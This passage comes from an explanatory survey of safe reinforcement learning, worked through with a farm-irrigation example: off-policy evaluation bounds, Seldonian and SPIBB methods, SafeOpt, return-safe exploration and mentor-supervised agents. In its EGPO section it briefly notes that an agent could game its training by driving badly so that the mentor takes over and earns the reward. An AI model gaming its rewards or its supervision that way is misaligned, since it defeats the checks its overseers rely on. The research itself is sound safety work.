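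They also transferred policies between simulators in six tasks, with five training runs for each method. SPiDR met the limit in all six, including a race-car task whose training simulator left out some physical effects present in the test simulator. Ordinary training and domain randomization failed to meet it in any task. Disagreement between simulators can therefore provide enough of a margin even when they share an omission. But five trials on one car and ten on one walking robot are too few to show how often it will.

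## Can a new policy be shown to clear the floor before it is run?

The farm's records list what the present controller did in past episodes and how each episode scored. The farmer can use them to estimate a new policy's value without a model of the soil or the weather, and compare the estimate with the floor F before running the policy. Estimating one policy's value from another policy's records is called off-policy evaluation.

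### Reweighting old episodes

Importance sampling, a standard technique for this, gives a recorded episode more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. Suppose that an episode has only one step and that the controller chooses at random between a short and a long watering:

| | Short watering | Long watering |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.5 | 8 |
| Controller's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
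| New policy's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight (new ÷ old) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Episodes in the records | 80 | 20 |

The controller averages 6. The weighted scores total 80 × 0.5 × 5.5 + 20 × 3 × 8 = 700, and dividing by 100 episodes gives 7, which is exactly what the new policy would average if it were run.

In a longer episode, the weights of all the steps multiply. For an episode of H steps, the estimate is

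total reward × π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/π_b(a_H|s_H),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and π_b is the baseline. The chance of rain doesn't appear because it is the same under both policies and cancels out.

The method needs a baseline that varies its actions. Thomas and colleagues note that importance sampling underestimates the performance of policies that take actions the baseline never takes. A lower bound is still valid, but it may be too low for any new policy to pass.

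### Why long episodes need so much data

Suppose the probabilities in the table apply at each of 10 steps. The controller's episodes most often have two long waterings, which gives a weight of 3² × 0.5⁸ = 0.035. An episode with ten has a weight of 59,049, but the controller produces one only about once in 10 million episodes. The weights average 1, and episodes with at least six long waterings contribute 63% of that average but make up only 0.6% of the controller's episodes. A small set of records may therefore contain none of them.

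The squared weight of a single step averages 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. The average squared weight of an episode therefore doubles with every step, and the variance of the weight after H steps is 2ᴴ − 1. Estimating the average weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 one-step episodes, about 100,000 10-step episodes or about 100 million 20-step episodes.

Small changes need much less data to check. If the new policy chose the long watering with a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.6, 17 episodes of 10 steps would be enough for the same precision.

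### From an estimate to a lower bound

To compare a policy with F, the farmer needs a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ. Standard bounds depend on the largest possible value, which is a serious problem when weights multiply. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) demonstrates this on a version of Mountain Car, a test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. With scores between 0 and 1 and episodes of 20 steps, the largest possible weighted score was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 recorded episodes was about 316.

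Their solution is to cap every weighted score at some number c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With Yᵢ as the capped score of episode i, s² as the sample variance of these scores and n as the number of episodes, the bound is

average of the Yᵢ − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) − √(2s²·ln(2/δ) / n).

A low cap cuts off more of the average, and a high cap makes the second term larger. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap, c, using a twentieth of the records and compute the bound from the rest. In the Mountain Car test, the average weighted score was 0.191 and the new 95% lower bound was 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality, a common textbook bound, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

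Suppose the farm's scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that a floor of 5.4 becomes 0.54. The capped scores average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 2 and c = 20. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound from 1,000 episodes is 0.36, so the policy fails the test. With 10,000 episodes the bound rises to 0.63, and the same policy passes.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the algorithm that may return "No Solution Found", uses this bound to search for a better policy. The user supplies F and δ, and the algorithm then takes three steps:

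1. It puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Using only the training set, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted value among those it expects to pass the test. This policy is the candidate.
3. It computes the candidate's lower bound from the test set. If the bound is at least F, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

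The split keeps the error rate at δ because the test data are not used to choose the candidate, and only one candidate is tested. Testing many policies on the same data, as with the farm's 1,000 watering policies, would make it likely that a bad one passes by luck.

When there are few records, the search tends to find a candidate that looks excellent on the training set and then fails. The algorithm can reduce this risk by considering only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. It uses cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set as a check, to decide how far the mixture may move from the initial policy.

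Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate tests. One assumes the average weighted score follows a normal distribution. The other, the bootstrap, resamples the records 2,000 times to see how much the average varies. Both usually need less data, but their error rates can exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use these tests "semi-safe".

With δ = 0.05, the algorithm with the strict bound found an improvement on Mountain Car from 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation. A version that collected data in stages and used the bootstrap needed as few as 50. The other tests used a small grid and a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's data. The algorithm never approved a policy below F in those tests, and it approved one in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car.

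Collecting data in stages means running each approved policy to gather records for the next search. Better policies produce more relevant records, so this method learned faster than a single search with the same number of episodes. But each search could approve a bad policy, and the paper originally stated that the probability of this ever happening in k searches was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the probability over ten searches could be as high as 50%. Setting δ to 0.005 for each search limits it to 5%, but increases the two deductions in the lower bound by 62% and 27%. The version used in the experiments also reuses old test data, so the strict proof covers it only until the first change of policy.

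All these guarantees assume that the records are accurate and that the future resembles the past. If the climate changes, a policy that would have worked only in earlier years may pass the test.

Niekum describes ways to reduce the number of records needed. One is to collect them with a policy chosen to reduce the estimate's variance, which can work better than collecting them with the policy being evaluated. Another is to start from a learned model's prediction and correct it with importance sampling. The correction removes the model's error on average, and the estimate varies less if the model is good.

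### Stating other requirements in the same way

A floor on reward protects only what the reward measures. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user add other requirements. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

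Pr(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−δ.

For the performance floor, g is F minus the policy's value. The farmer could add a second requirement, where g is the new policy's expected water use minus the controller's. If δ is 0.05 for each, the chance of violating at least one is at most 0.1.

The user only needs to know how to measure water use in a recorded episode, and the algorithm estimates how much water a new policy would use. As before, it searches for a candidate policy and then runs a safety test on it.

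In one experiment, the Seldonian algorithm adjusted a calculator that sets insulin doses before meals for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A new policy was not allowed to increase low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did increase it, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find improvements from one to five months of data. The experiment was a proof of principle, and the framework can't prevent harm that the user never thought to measure.

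### Testing before every episode

Off-policy tests can also control exploration while an agent learns. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses them to keep the running-total promise. Before each episode, its algorithm, COPTIMIST, makes the same kind of check as Garcelon and colleagues' algorithms, and runs the baseline if the proposed policy fails. But it computes the pessimistic values by importance sampling from all the episodes so far, instead of using a learned model.

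The records come from many policies, which keeps the weights smaller. COPTIMIST divides the new policy's probability of producing an episode by the average probability across all the policies run so far. If the new policy produced half of the records, no weight can exceed 2, compared with a largest weight of 59,049 in the 10-step example.

Daoudi and colleagues prove that COPTIMIST meets its performance guarantee with high probability and that the regret from baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. The proof requires every policy the agent might choose to overlap enough with the earlier ones.

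In a small grid with a trap, both COPTIMIST and Garcelon and colleagues' model-based method for fixed-length episodes met the performance requirement. The model-based method had lower regret, as expected with few states. COPTIMIST can also handle continuous states. On Mountain Car, with α = 0.5, it met the requirement and performed almost as well as an unconstrained learner, which fell below it early on. However, the theoretical safety allowances were limited by hand because the full allowances made learning much slower, and the proof doesn't cover that change.

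A version for larger problems replaced importance sampling with neural networks that predict a policy's value, and used disagreement between the networks to measure uncertainty. On two simulated robots, this version met the performance requirement most of the time. Because the networks overestimated values, it had to aim for a stricter requirement than the real one.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

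The amount of data that importance sampling needs for safe policy improvement grows exponentially with episode length, according to a result cited by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their method, SPIBB, returns to a learned model but restricts where the new policy may differ from the baseline. If the data contain fewer than N∧ observations of an action in a given state, the new policy must take that action there with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value under the model, chosen from those with at least N∧ observations in that state.

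Suppose N∧ is 50 and the records for moist soil are as follows:

| Watering | Observations | Controller's probability | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 120 | 60% | 0% |
| Medium | 70 | 35% | 95% |
| Long | 10 | 5% | 5% |

The model's estimate is higher for medium watering than for short, so medium gets their combined 95%. Long watering stays at 5% even if its estimate is the highest, because ten observations are too few for a reliable estimate.

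SPIBB compares the new policy with the baseline, as Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret does, so it needs the baseline policy but not its value. With probability at least 1−δ, the new policy's value is at least V(π_b) − ζ. With V̂ as the value in the learned model, the permitted loss is

ζ = (4V_max / (1−γ)) · √((2/N∧) · ln(2SA·2ˢ/δ)) − [V̂(π) − V̂(π_b)].

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible value and γ is the discount factor. If the expert is right that the controller scores at least 6, the new policy scores at least 6 − ζ, so ζ has to be at most 0.6 to guarantee the floor F = 5.4.

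Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in a 5 × 5 grid where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They repeated the test on 100,000 random datasets and averaged the worst 1% of runs. An ordinary algorithm that treated its model as accurate improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often learned a disastrous policy because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline except for slight losses when the threshold was small and the dataset had only ten episodes.

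Maximising the pessimistic value did badly in this test. The resulting policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Their worst-case value was the best available but still poor. SPIBB avoids this because it copies the baseline where it lacks data.

SPIBB helps most when the baseline is good. In randomly generated problems with 50 states and a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline and few records, SPIBB was too cautious, and simply trusting the model worked better.

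A variant lets the new policy take a poorly documented action less often than the baseline, but never more often. In the table, it could drop long watering entirely if the model's estimate of that action's value was low. This variant has no safety proof, but it was usually safer and performed better in the experiments. One likely reason is that baselines tend to take good actions more often, so a rare action is more likely to be bad. The advantage disappeared when the data came from random actions.

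Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network in a simulated helicopter task, estimating the counts from similar states. An ordinary deep learning algorithm produced a policy significantly worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average, and also in the worst 10% of runs if the threshold was at least 8. Satija, Thomas and colleagues later combined SPIBB with Seldonian constraints in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021).

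### How far data requirements have fallen

The guarantee requires far more data than these experiments used. For the farm, take γ = 0.9 (a horizon of about 10 steps), V_max = 10, 50 states, 5 valve settings and δ = 0.05. If we ignore any predicted gain, ζ = 0.6 requires N∧ to be about 39 million observations of each action in each state. The formula is looser than the earlier calculation for 10-step episodes, partly because it covers tasks that never end and rewards that may be negative.

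*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the required number of observations without changing the algorithm. Its proof replaces each transition with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the soil become dry?" and, if not, "Does it stay moist?" Each question involves only one unknown probability. The required number then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For the farm, it falls from 39 million to about 14 million, or to about 11 million with a more exact calculation. With 1,000 states, the simpler calculation reduces it by a factor of about 32.

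In practice, users set the threshold by hand. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses N∧ = 10 because it gave the best compromise in experiments. Under the original formula, that threshold would allow a loss of nearly 1,200 points on the farm's 10-point scale, so the guarantee would be worthless. SPIBB may still work well with such a threshold, but the evidence for that is experimental.

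Knowledge of how the environment works can reduce the data needed much further. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool observations that depend on the same unknown probability. If the farm's pump is equally likely to fail in every soil state, each use of the pump provides evidence for all of them. A second technique, which needs no records, removes actions whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome.

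Across 1,024 random datasets for each environment, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a grid and in a rock-paper-scissors game. Removing bad actions saved about as much in two other environments but had no effect in the remaining three. The savings came with a new risk, because one wrong estimate now affected many states. The worst runs sometimes fell below the baseline, and by more than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold reduced these losses and kept the data savings. All the losses were within ζ, but ζ was large. In the 20-round rock-paper-scissors game, it was about 41 with a threshold of 200 and 19 with a threshold of 1,000.

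In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend safe policy improvement to agents that keep collecting data and learn a neural model of their environment. They prove that each update improves the policy if the new policy stays close enough to the current one and the model's errors are small. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods, including PPO. The guarantee is relative to the agent's current policy, so an expert's floor would still need a separate check.

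*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds knowledge of which states are unsafe. A "shield" uses this knowledge and the existing records to remove actions that could be too dangerous, and the algorithm then improves the policy using only the remaining actions. The shield raised average and worst-case performance, especially when there were few records.

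## How can an agent explore when every single trial must be safe?

A drone that crashes on its third test flight may never fly again, even if the first two flights went well. When every trial must be safe, the agent has to start from something it knows is safe and gradually extend that knowledge.

### A safe region that grows

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems where the agent repeatedly picks a setting and observes a noisy score. SafeOpt needs a floor F, at least one setting that is safe to start from, and a limit on how quickly the average score can change as the setting changes. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the average score of every setting, including untried ones. Each prediction has a standard deviation, which is small near settings the agent has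 tried and larger further away.

Suppose the irrigation controller has one dial, which determines how dry the soil must be before the valve opens. The dial is now at 4, and repeated episodes have given that setting a lower bound of 7.5. The agronomist is sure that moving the dial by one unit changes the average score by at most 2 points, and F is 6. A setting x units away then scores at least 7.5 − 2x, which is 6 or more as long as x is at most 0.75. The agent can therefore try any setting from 3.25 to 4.75. In general, with ℓ(s) as the lower bound for a safe setting s and L as the maximum change per unit, SafeOpt accepts a new setting s′ if

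ℓ(s) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ F.

If trials at 4.75 give a lower bound of 6.8 on the score there, the safe region extends by another 0.4, to 5.15. If they give only 6.1, it extends by 0.05. The region grows slowly where scores are close to the floor and stops where they reach it. If every setting between 6 and 7 scores below the floor of 6, the agent will never cross that gap, even if the best setting on the dial is 8.

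SafeOpt considers safe settings that could turn out to be the best and safe settings that could enlarge the safe region, and it tries whichever has the widest interval between its lower and upper bounds. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, the simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the region and got stuck. SafeOpt can waste trials too. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that it expands the region even in directions that the data already show to be poor.

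With probability at least 1−δ, every setting SafeOpt tries has an average score of at least F. After enough trials, it also finds a setting as close as desired to the best one that any algorithm could safely reach with measurements of that precision. The guarantee covers only average scores, so an individual episode can still score below F. It also depends on knowing the maximum rate of change, which *Transductive Active Learning* notes is critical for safety and usually unknown.

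The medical test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrodes along the spine can activate the leg muscles and aid rehabilitation, but bad configurations are often painful. Sui and colleagues fitted their model to 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, then had the algorithms choose among these configurations in simulation. A standard algorithm that ignored the safety threshold soon picked a configuration below it. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations.

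### Tuning a drone in 30 flights

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied SafeOpt to a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The algorithm tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects errors in its position and speed. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre sideways and was scored on the next five seconds. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of these numbers, including some certain to cause a crash.

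The safe optimiser began with a stable but poor drone controller and first tried very similar ones. It then took larger steps to expand the safe region, and finally searched more finely around the best combinations of settings. In 30 experiments it never tried a controller below the performance threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth. An ordinary optimiser would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable, because its model was least certain there.

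The floor has to be lower than the starting controller's performance. As Berkenkamp and colleagues explain, the safe region can't grow if the two are equal. On the farm, if the present setting really averages 6 and F is also 6, the agent can't move the dial at all, however much data it has. With F = 5.4, it could move the dial by up to 0.3 units.

Their version does not use a separate limit on the rate of change. It accepts any setting whose lower bound in the Gaussian process is above F, a shortcut that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also finds in other popular variants. The model's own smoothness assumptions then have to replace that limit. Its intervals were also much narrower than those in the original proof. If δ is 0.05 and 30 trials can provide at most one nat of information about the scores, the formula from Sui and colleagues requires intervals of at least 280 standard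 deviations on either side of the prediction by the 30th trial. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2. With intervals as wide as the formula requires, the algorithm would hardly have moved from its starting point, so the drone's safety record depended on a sensible choice of model and not on the theorem.

A drone may also have to keep its speed or its distance from a wall within limits. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several such constraints, each with its own model.

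### Being able to return

SafeOpt can choose any safe setting at any time, but a moving agent can only go where its present position allows. It may reach a place that is safe in itself but has no safe way out. On the farm, the agent could earn an excellent score today by draining the reservoir to keep the soil perfectly moist, but the soil would then dry out whatever the agent did.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. If someone recalled the agent at a random moment, it would have to get home with at least a chosen probability. A single return policy has to achieve that probability on average across all plausible models, weighted by how plausible each one is. The policy must be the same for every model because the agent can't tell which model is true. If the way back is through a western valley in one model and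 an eastern valley in another, the agent may take the wrong one.

Finding the policies that meet this condition is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They replace the many possible models with their average and subtract a penalty wherever the models differ on the next state. This can make the agent too cautious, and in one small example it doubled the estimated chance of getting stuck. They note that the same calculation can include a minimum expected total reward.

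They tested the method on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in its uncertainty.

| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
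| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without a requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. It learned more than twice as much under even the strictest requirement in the table. But a rover that had to be certain of returning could not explore at all.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines the return requirement with SafeOpt's growing region. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new state only if the state's lower bound is above the threshold, the agent can reach it from the safe region, and the agent can get back through safe states. With probability at least 1−δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen precision.

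On a smaller map of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. Without the return check, the rover obeyed the slope limit but quickly reached a place with no safe exit. With the return check but no slope limit, it attempted an unsafe slope at the edge of the crater. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model for this terrain and used narrower intervals than the proof requires. Their method also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each move would take it if the move were safe. This is nearly true for a rover on solid ground but not for the farm, where nobody knows exactly how wet the soil will be tomorrow.

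### Rewriting a floor as a cap on cost

When the results of actions are uncertain, the agent can learn a model and check policies against a set of plausible models, as in pessimistic planning. Recent algorithms of this kind limit expected cost, so using them with a performance floor requires a conversion. If the reward per step is never more than R, let the cost of each step be R minus its reward. Over an episode of H steps,

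expected cost = H · R − value of the policy.

The value is therefore at least F exactly when the expected cost is at most d = H · R − F, so the farm's floor of 5.4 became a cost limit of 4.6. With a discount factor γ and no fixed end to the episode, the limit is d = R/(1−γ) − F, and F must also be discounted. The agronomist's figure of 6 is an undiscounted sum over 10 steps, so she would have to estimate the discounted total separately.

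A cap on cost can also limit the chance of an accident. If an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost is the probability of an accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses a discounted version of this approach.

### Handing over to a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues that falls back on a cautious policy, requires that policy to meet the cost limit in every model that is plausible at the start. The policy might come from a simulator or from old records. The switching rule lets the agent keep control at step t if

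cost so far + γᵗ · (pessimistic cost of this action, followed by the cautious policy) < d.

For the farm, where rewards are not discounted, this is the same as requiring that the reward so far plus the pessimistic reward still to come exceed F. Suppose the agent has earned 2.6 points in four steps and proposes a long watering. If watering and then following the present controller would earn at least 3.1 more in every plausible model, the total is at least 5.7, above the floor of 5.4, so the agent may go ahead. Suppose the watering earns 0.3, and the pessimistic reward still to come with the next experiment is 2.3. The total is only 5.2, so the controller takes over.

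SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost wherever its average model is uncertain, much as SPiDR does, instead of searching for the worst model. It trains the agent's policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the rule would hand over control to the cautious policy. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would go on to collect, so it learns to avoid a handover if it can get more reward by staying in control. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations leads the agent to collect data that can later be used to prove more policies safe.

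Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1−δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the environment is smooth enough to learn efficiently. The proofs assume smooth dynamics with known constants and normally distributed disturbances.

The safety result seems too strong for the rule as written when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose the agent considers an action just before the weather changes, with rain and dry weather equally likely. If the controller took over afterwards, the episode would total 7.5 with rain and 3.5 without. The average is 5.5, so the rule allows the action. If it stays dry, the controller takes over and the total is 3.5. If it rains, the rule lets the agent experiment further, which can lower the expected total to just above the floor of 5.4. The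 overall average is then about 4.5, well below the floor, even though the agent's model is exactly right. The rule could avoid this by limiting how much worse each action is than using the controller from the same state, because rain would then create no extra room for experiments. Xu and colleagues' limit on a patient's deficit works this way.

In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. Its final performance was at least as good as that of every other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images, and when the cautious policy came from 2 million recorded steps.

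The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in both steering and position measurements. Over five training runs, the car ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. Like SPiDR, these versions measure uncertainty by how much the models disagree, which can miss errors that the models share.

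### Checking the whole policy first

An agent can also check a whole policy before an episode starts. This avoids the problem with luck, because the check averages over good and bad weather. *ActSafe* allows a policy only if its expected cost is within the limit in every plausible model. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs whichever safe policy would take it through the situations it is most uncertain about. Each episode narrows the set of plausible models, so more policies pass the check. After these episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward.

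The paper proves that every episode is safe with probability at least 1−δ, and that the final policy is close to the best one within reach. But its bound on the number of episodes needed grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the bound by at least 64.

On two small control tasks with Gaussian-process models, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on its average prediction did incur costs, though it later earned more reward. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe first needed 200,000 steps of data collection, under 5% of all the data, in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. Afterwards it broke the safety limit far less than earlier methods. A real machine would need some other way to keep those initial steps safe.

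Vignola and colleagues criticise ActSafe and SOOPER as too conservative, and note that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of random models at the start and requires each policy to meet a slightly stricter cost limit in all of them. As data arrive, it adjusts any model that makes implausible predictions. If there are enough models, at least one is probably very close to the real environment. The agent doesn't need to know which one, because its policy must be safe in all of them, and the stricter limit covers the small difference between that model and the real environment.

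The extra margin is

closeness · √(number of state variables) · T² · C / σ,

where T is the number of steps, C the highest cost per step and σ the size of the random disturbances. With one state variable, 10 steps, a highest cost of 1, σ = 0.5 and a model within 0.001 of reality, the margin is 0.2. The farm's cost limit would fall from 4.6 to 4.4, which is the same as raising the floor from 5.4 to 5.6. The present controller would still pass if it scored at least 5.6 in every sampled model.

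The number of models that the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If one variable requires about 440 models at δ = 0.05, four equally complex variables require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

SBSRL maximises reward, but only among safe policies that pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the agent runs it. If no safe policy is informative enough, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring. On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL reached the best performance sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

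| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The whole policy, in the worst plausible model | Each action followed by the cautious policy, in the worst plausible model | The whole policy, in every sampled model |
| When | Before each episode | Before each step | Before each episode |
| How it explores | Ignores reward at first | Adds a bonus for uncertainty | Requires a minimum of uncertainty |

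Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on a race car that had to drive around tyres. They first trained it on recordings of real driving, then let it learn on the car. In three training runs it improved on the initial policy and kept its average cost within the limit. A version that used only the average prediction had more costly collisions.

The drone and the two race-car experiments are encouraging, but Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-authored all three papers. The race-car experiments total eight training runs on closely related tasks, and people could reset the car between episodes. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both list two open problems, which are learning without resets and providing guarantees for particular states instead of for the expected cost of an episode.

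### When an expert takes over

A domain expert may be better at spotting a bad action than at estimating a score. The expert can then act as a mentor, watching the agent and taking over when necessary, as a driving instructor does.

Wagener and colleagues use a backup policy as the mentor. Their algorithm, SAILR, compares the estimated chance of an accident after the agent's proposed action with the chance if the backup policy acted instead. If the agent's action is riskier by more than a set threshold, the backup takes over. Training treats each takeover as the end of the episode and penalizes it, so the agent learns to avoid actions that lead to one. The aim is a policy that is safe without supervision.

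If the learning algorithm comes within a small error e of the best result in this modified problem, the final policy's discounted accident probability is at most that of the backup policy plus e. For example, if the backup's probability is 1% and e is 0.5%, the bound is 1.5%. A less reliable backup raises the bound, however well the agent learns.

Performance suffers if the backup intervenes when it shouldn't. Compared with any other policy, the agent's loss is at most 2P/(1−γ) + e, where P is the probability that the backup would have overridden that policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the backup would override the best policy 5% of the time, the loss could be about 1 point out of a maximum of 10. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training episodes of standard methods and still learned policies that performed well.

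In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) let the mentor take over whenever it would have been unlikely to choose the agent's action. The mentor's actions also serve as demonstrations. The agent could exploit this by driving badly so that the mentor takes over and earns the reward. Their method, EGPO, therefore penalises the agent when takeovers exceed a set frequency.

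Let p be the highest probability, in any state, that the mentor's own next action is unsafe. Let τ be how likely the mentor must be to choose an action for the agent to be allowed to take it, and let K measure the range of actions that pass this test. The expected discounted number of failures during training is then at most

p/(1−γ) · (1 + 1/τ + γK/(1−γ)).

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound on failures is 0.01 for a mentor acting alone. For a supervised agent with τ = 0.5 and K = 1, it is 0.12, twelve times as high. Halving the mentor's error rate halves the bound, and a stricter test lowers it but gives the agent less freedom. With γ = 0.99 and the other values unchanged, the supervised agent's bound is 10.2 failures, which is useless as a guarantee. In a driving simulator, Peng and colleagues found EGPO safer than earlier methods both during and after training. However, a person could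 not easily serve as the mentor, because the mentor has to state how likely it would be to take each action the agent proposes.

SAILR and EGPO also need different information about the mentor. SAILR's backup policy must be safe only from the usual starting state, though the algorithm also needs estimates of that policy's accident risk in other states. EGPO's bound requires the mentor to be reliable in every state, including states that only a beginner would get into. A driving instructor's own accident record is weak evidence of how well she can recover a car that a student has put into a skid.

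## What if an unknown action could do permanent damage?

The methods so far assume limits on what an untried action can do. SafeOpt needs a cap on how quickly scores change between settings, CUCRL2 assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, and many other algorithms assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Without such assumptions, any untried action might lead into a trap from which the agent could never get back to good performance.

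Suppose the farm has an unlabelled valve. Opening it may release clean water from an aquifer, after which every episode would score 10, or it may let brine into the field, after which every episode would score 0. If the valve stays closed, the best policy averages 8. The agent's data look the same in both cases until it opens the valve, so it can't learn from the rest of the farm what the valve does.

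If the agent opens the valve with probability p, its long-run loss per episode is 2(1−p) if the water is clean and 8p if it is brine. The larger of these two losses is smallest at p = 0.2, where both are 1.6 points per episode. Worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to time for any algorithm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a similar puzzle the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They group the known ways around it into assuming that the agent can recover from any error, giving it prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help.

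### Why an agent that must become optimal has to try everything

Regret compares the agent with the best policy followed from the start, so a single fatal mistake can leave the agent with high regret. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal, requiring only that the agent eventually do as well as any policy could from its present position. An agent with a field full of brine meets this goal, because no policy can score more than 0 there.

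Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous. They study agents that become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an agent has to try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the opportunity.

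Suppose the agent has briefly opened the valve three times, with no effect, and never opens it again. Some computable environment behaves like the real farm until the fourth opening, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's data fit both environments equally well. If the agent were in the second one, it would never get that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of openings, so an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop trying the valve.

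If each opening has a 1% chance of letting in brine, the field has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 openings, and that chance falls towards zero as the openings continue. In general, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually runs out of recognisable opportunities to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause its own destruction "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity to reach that point.

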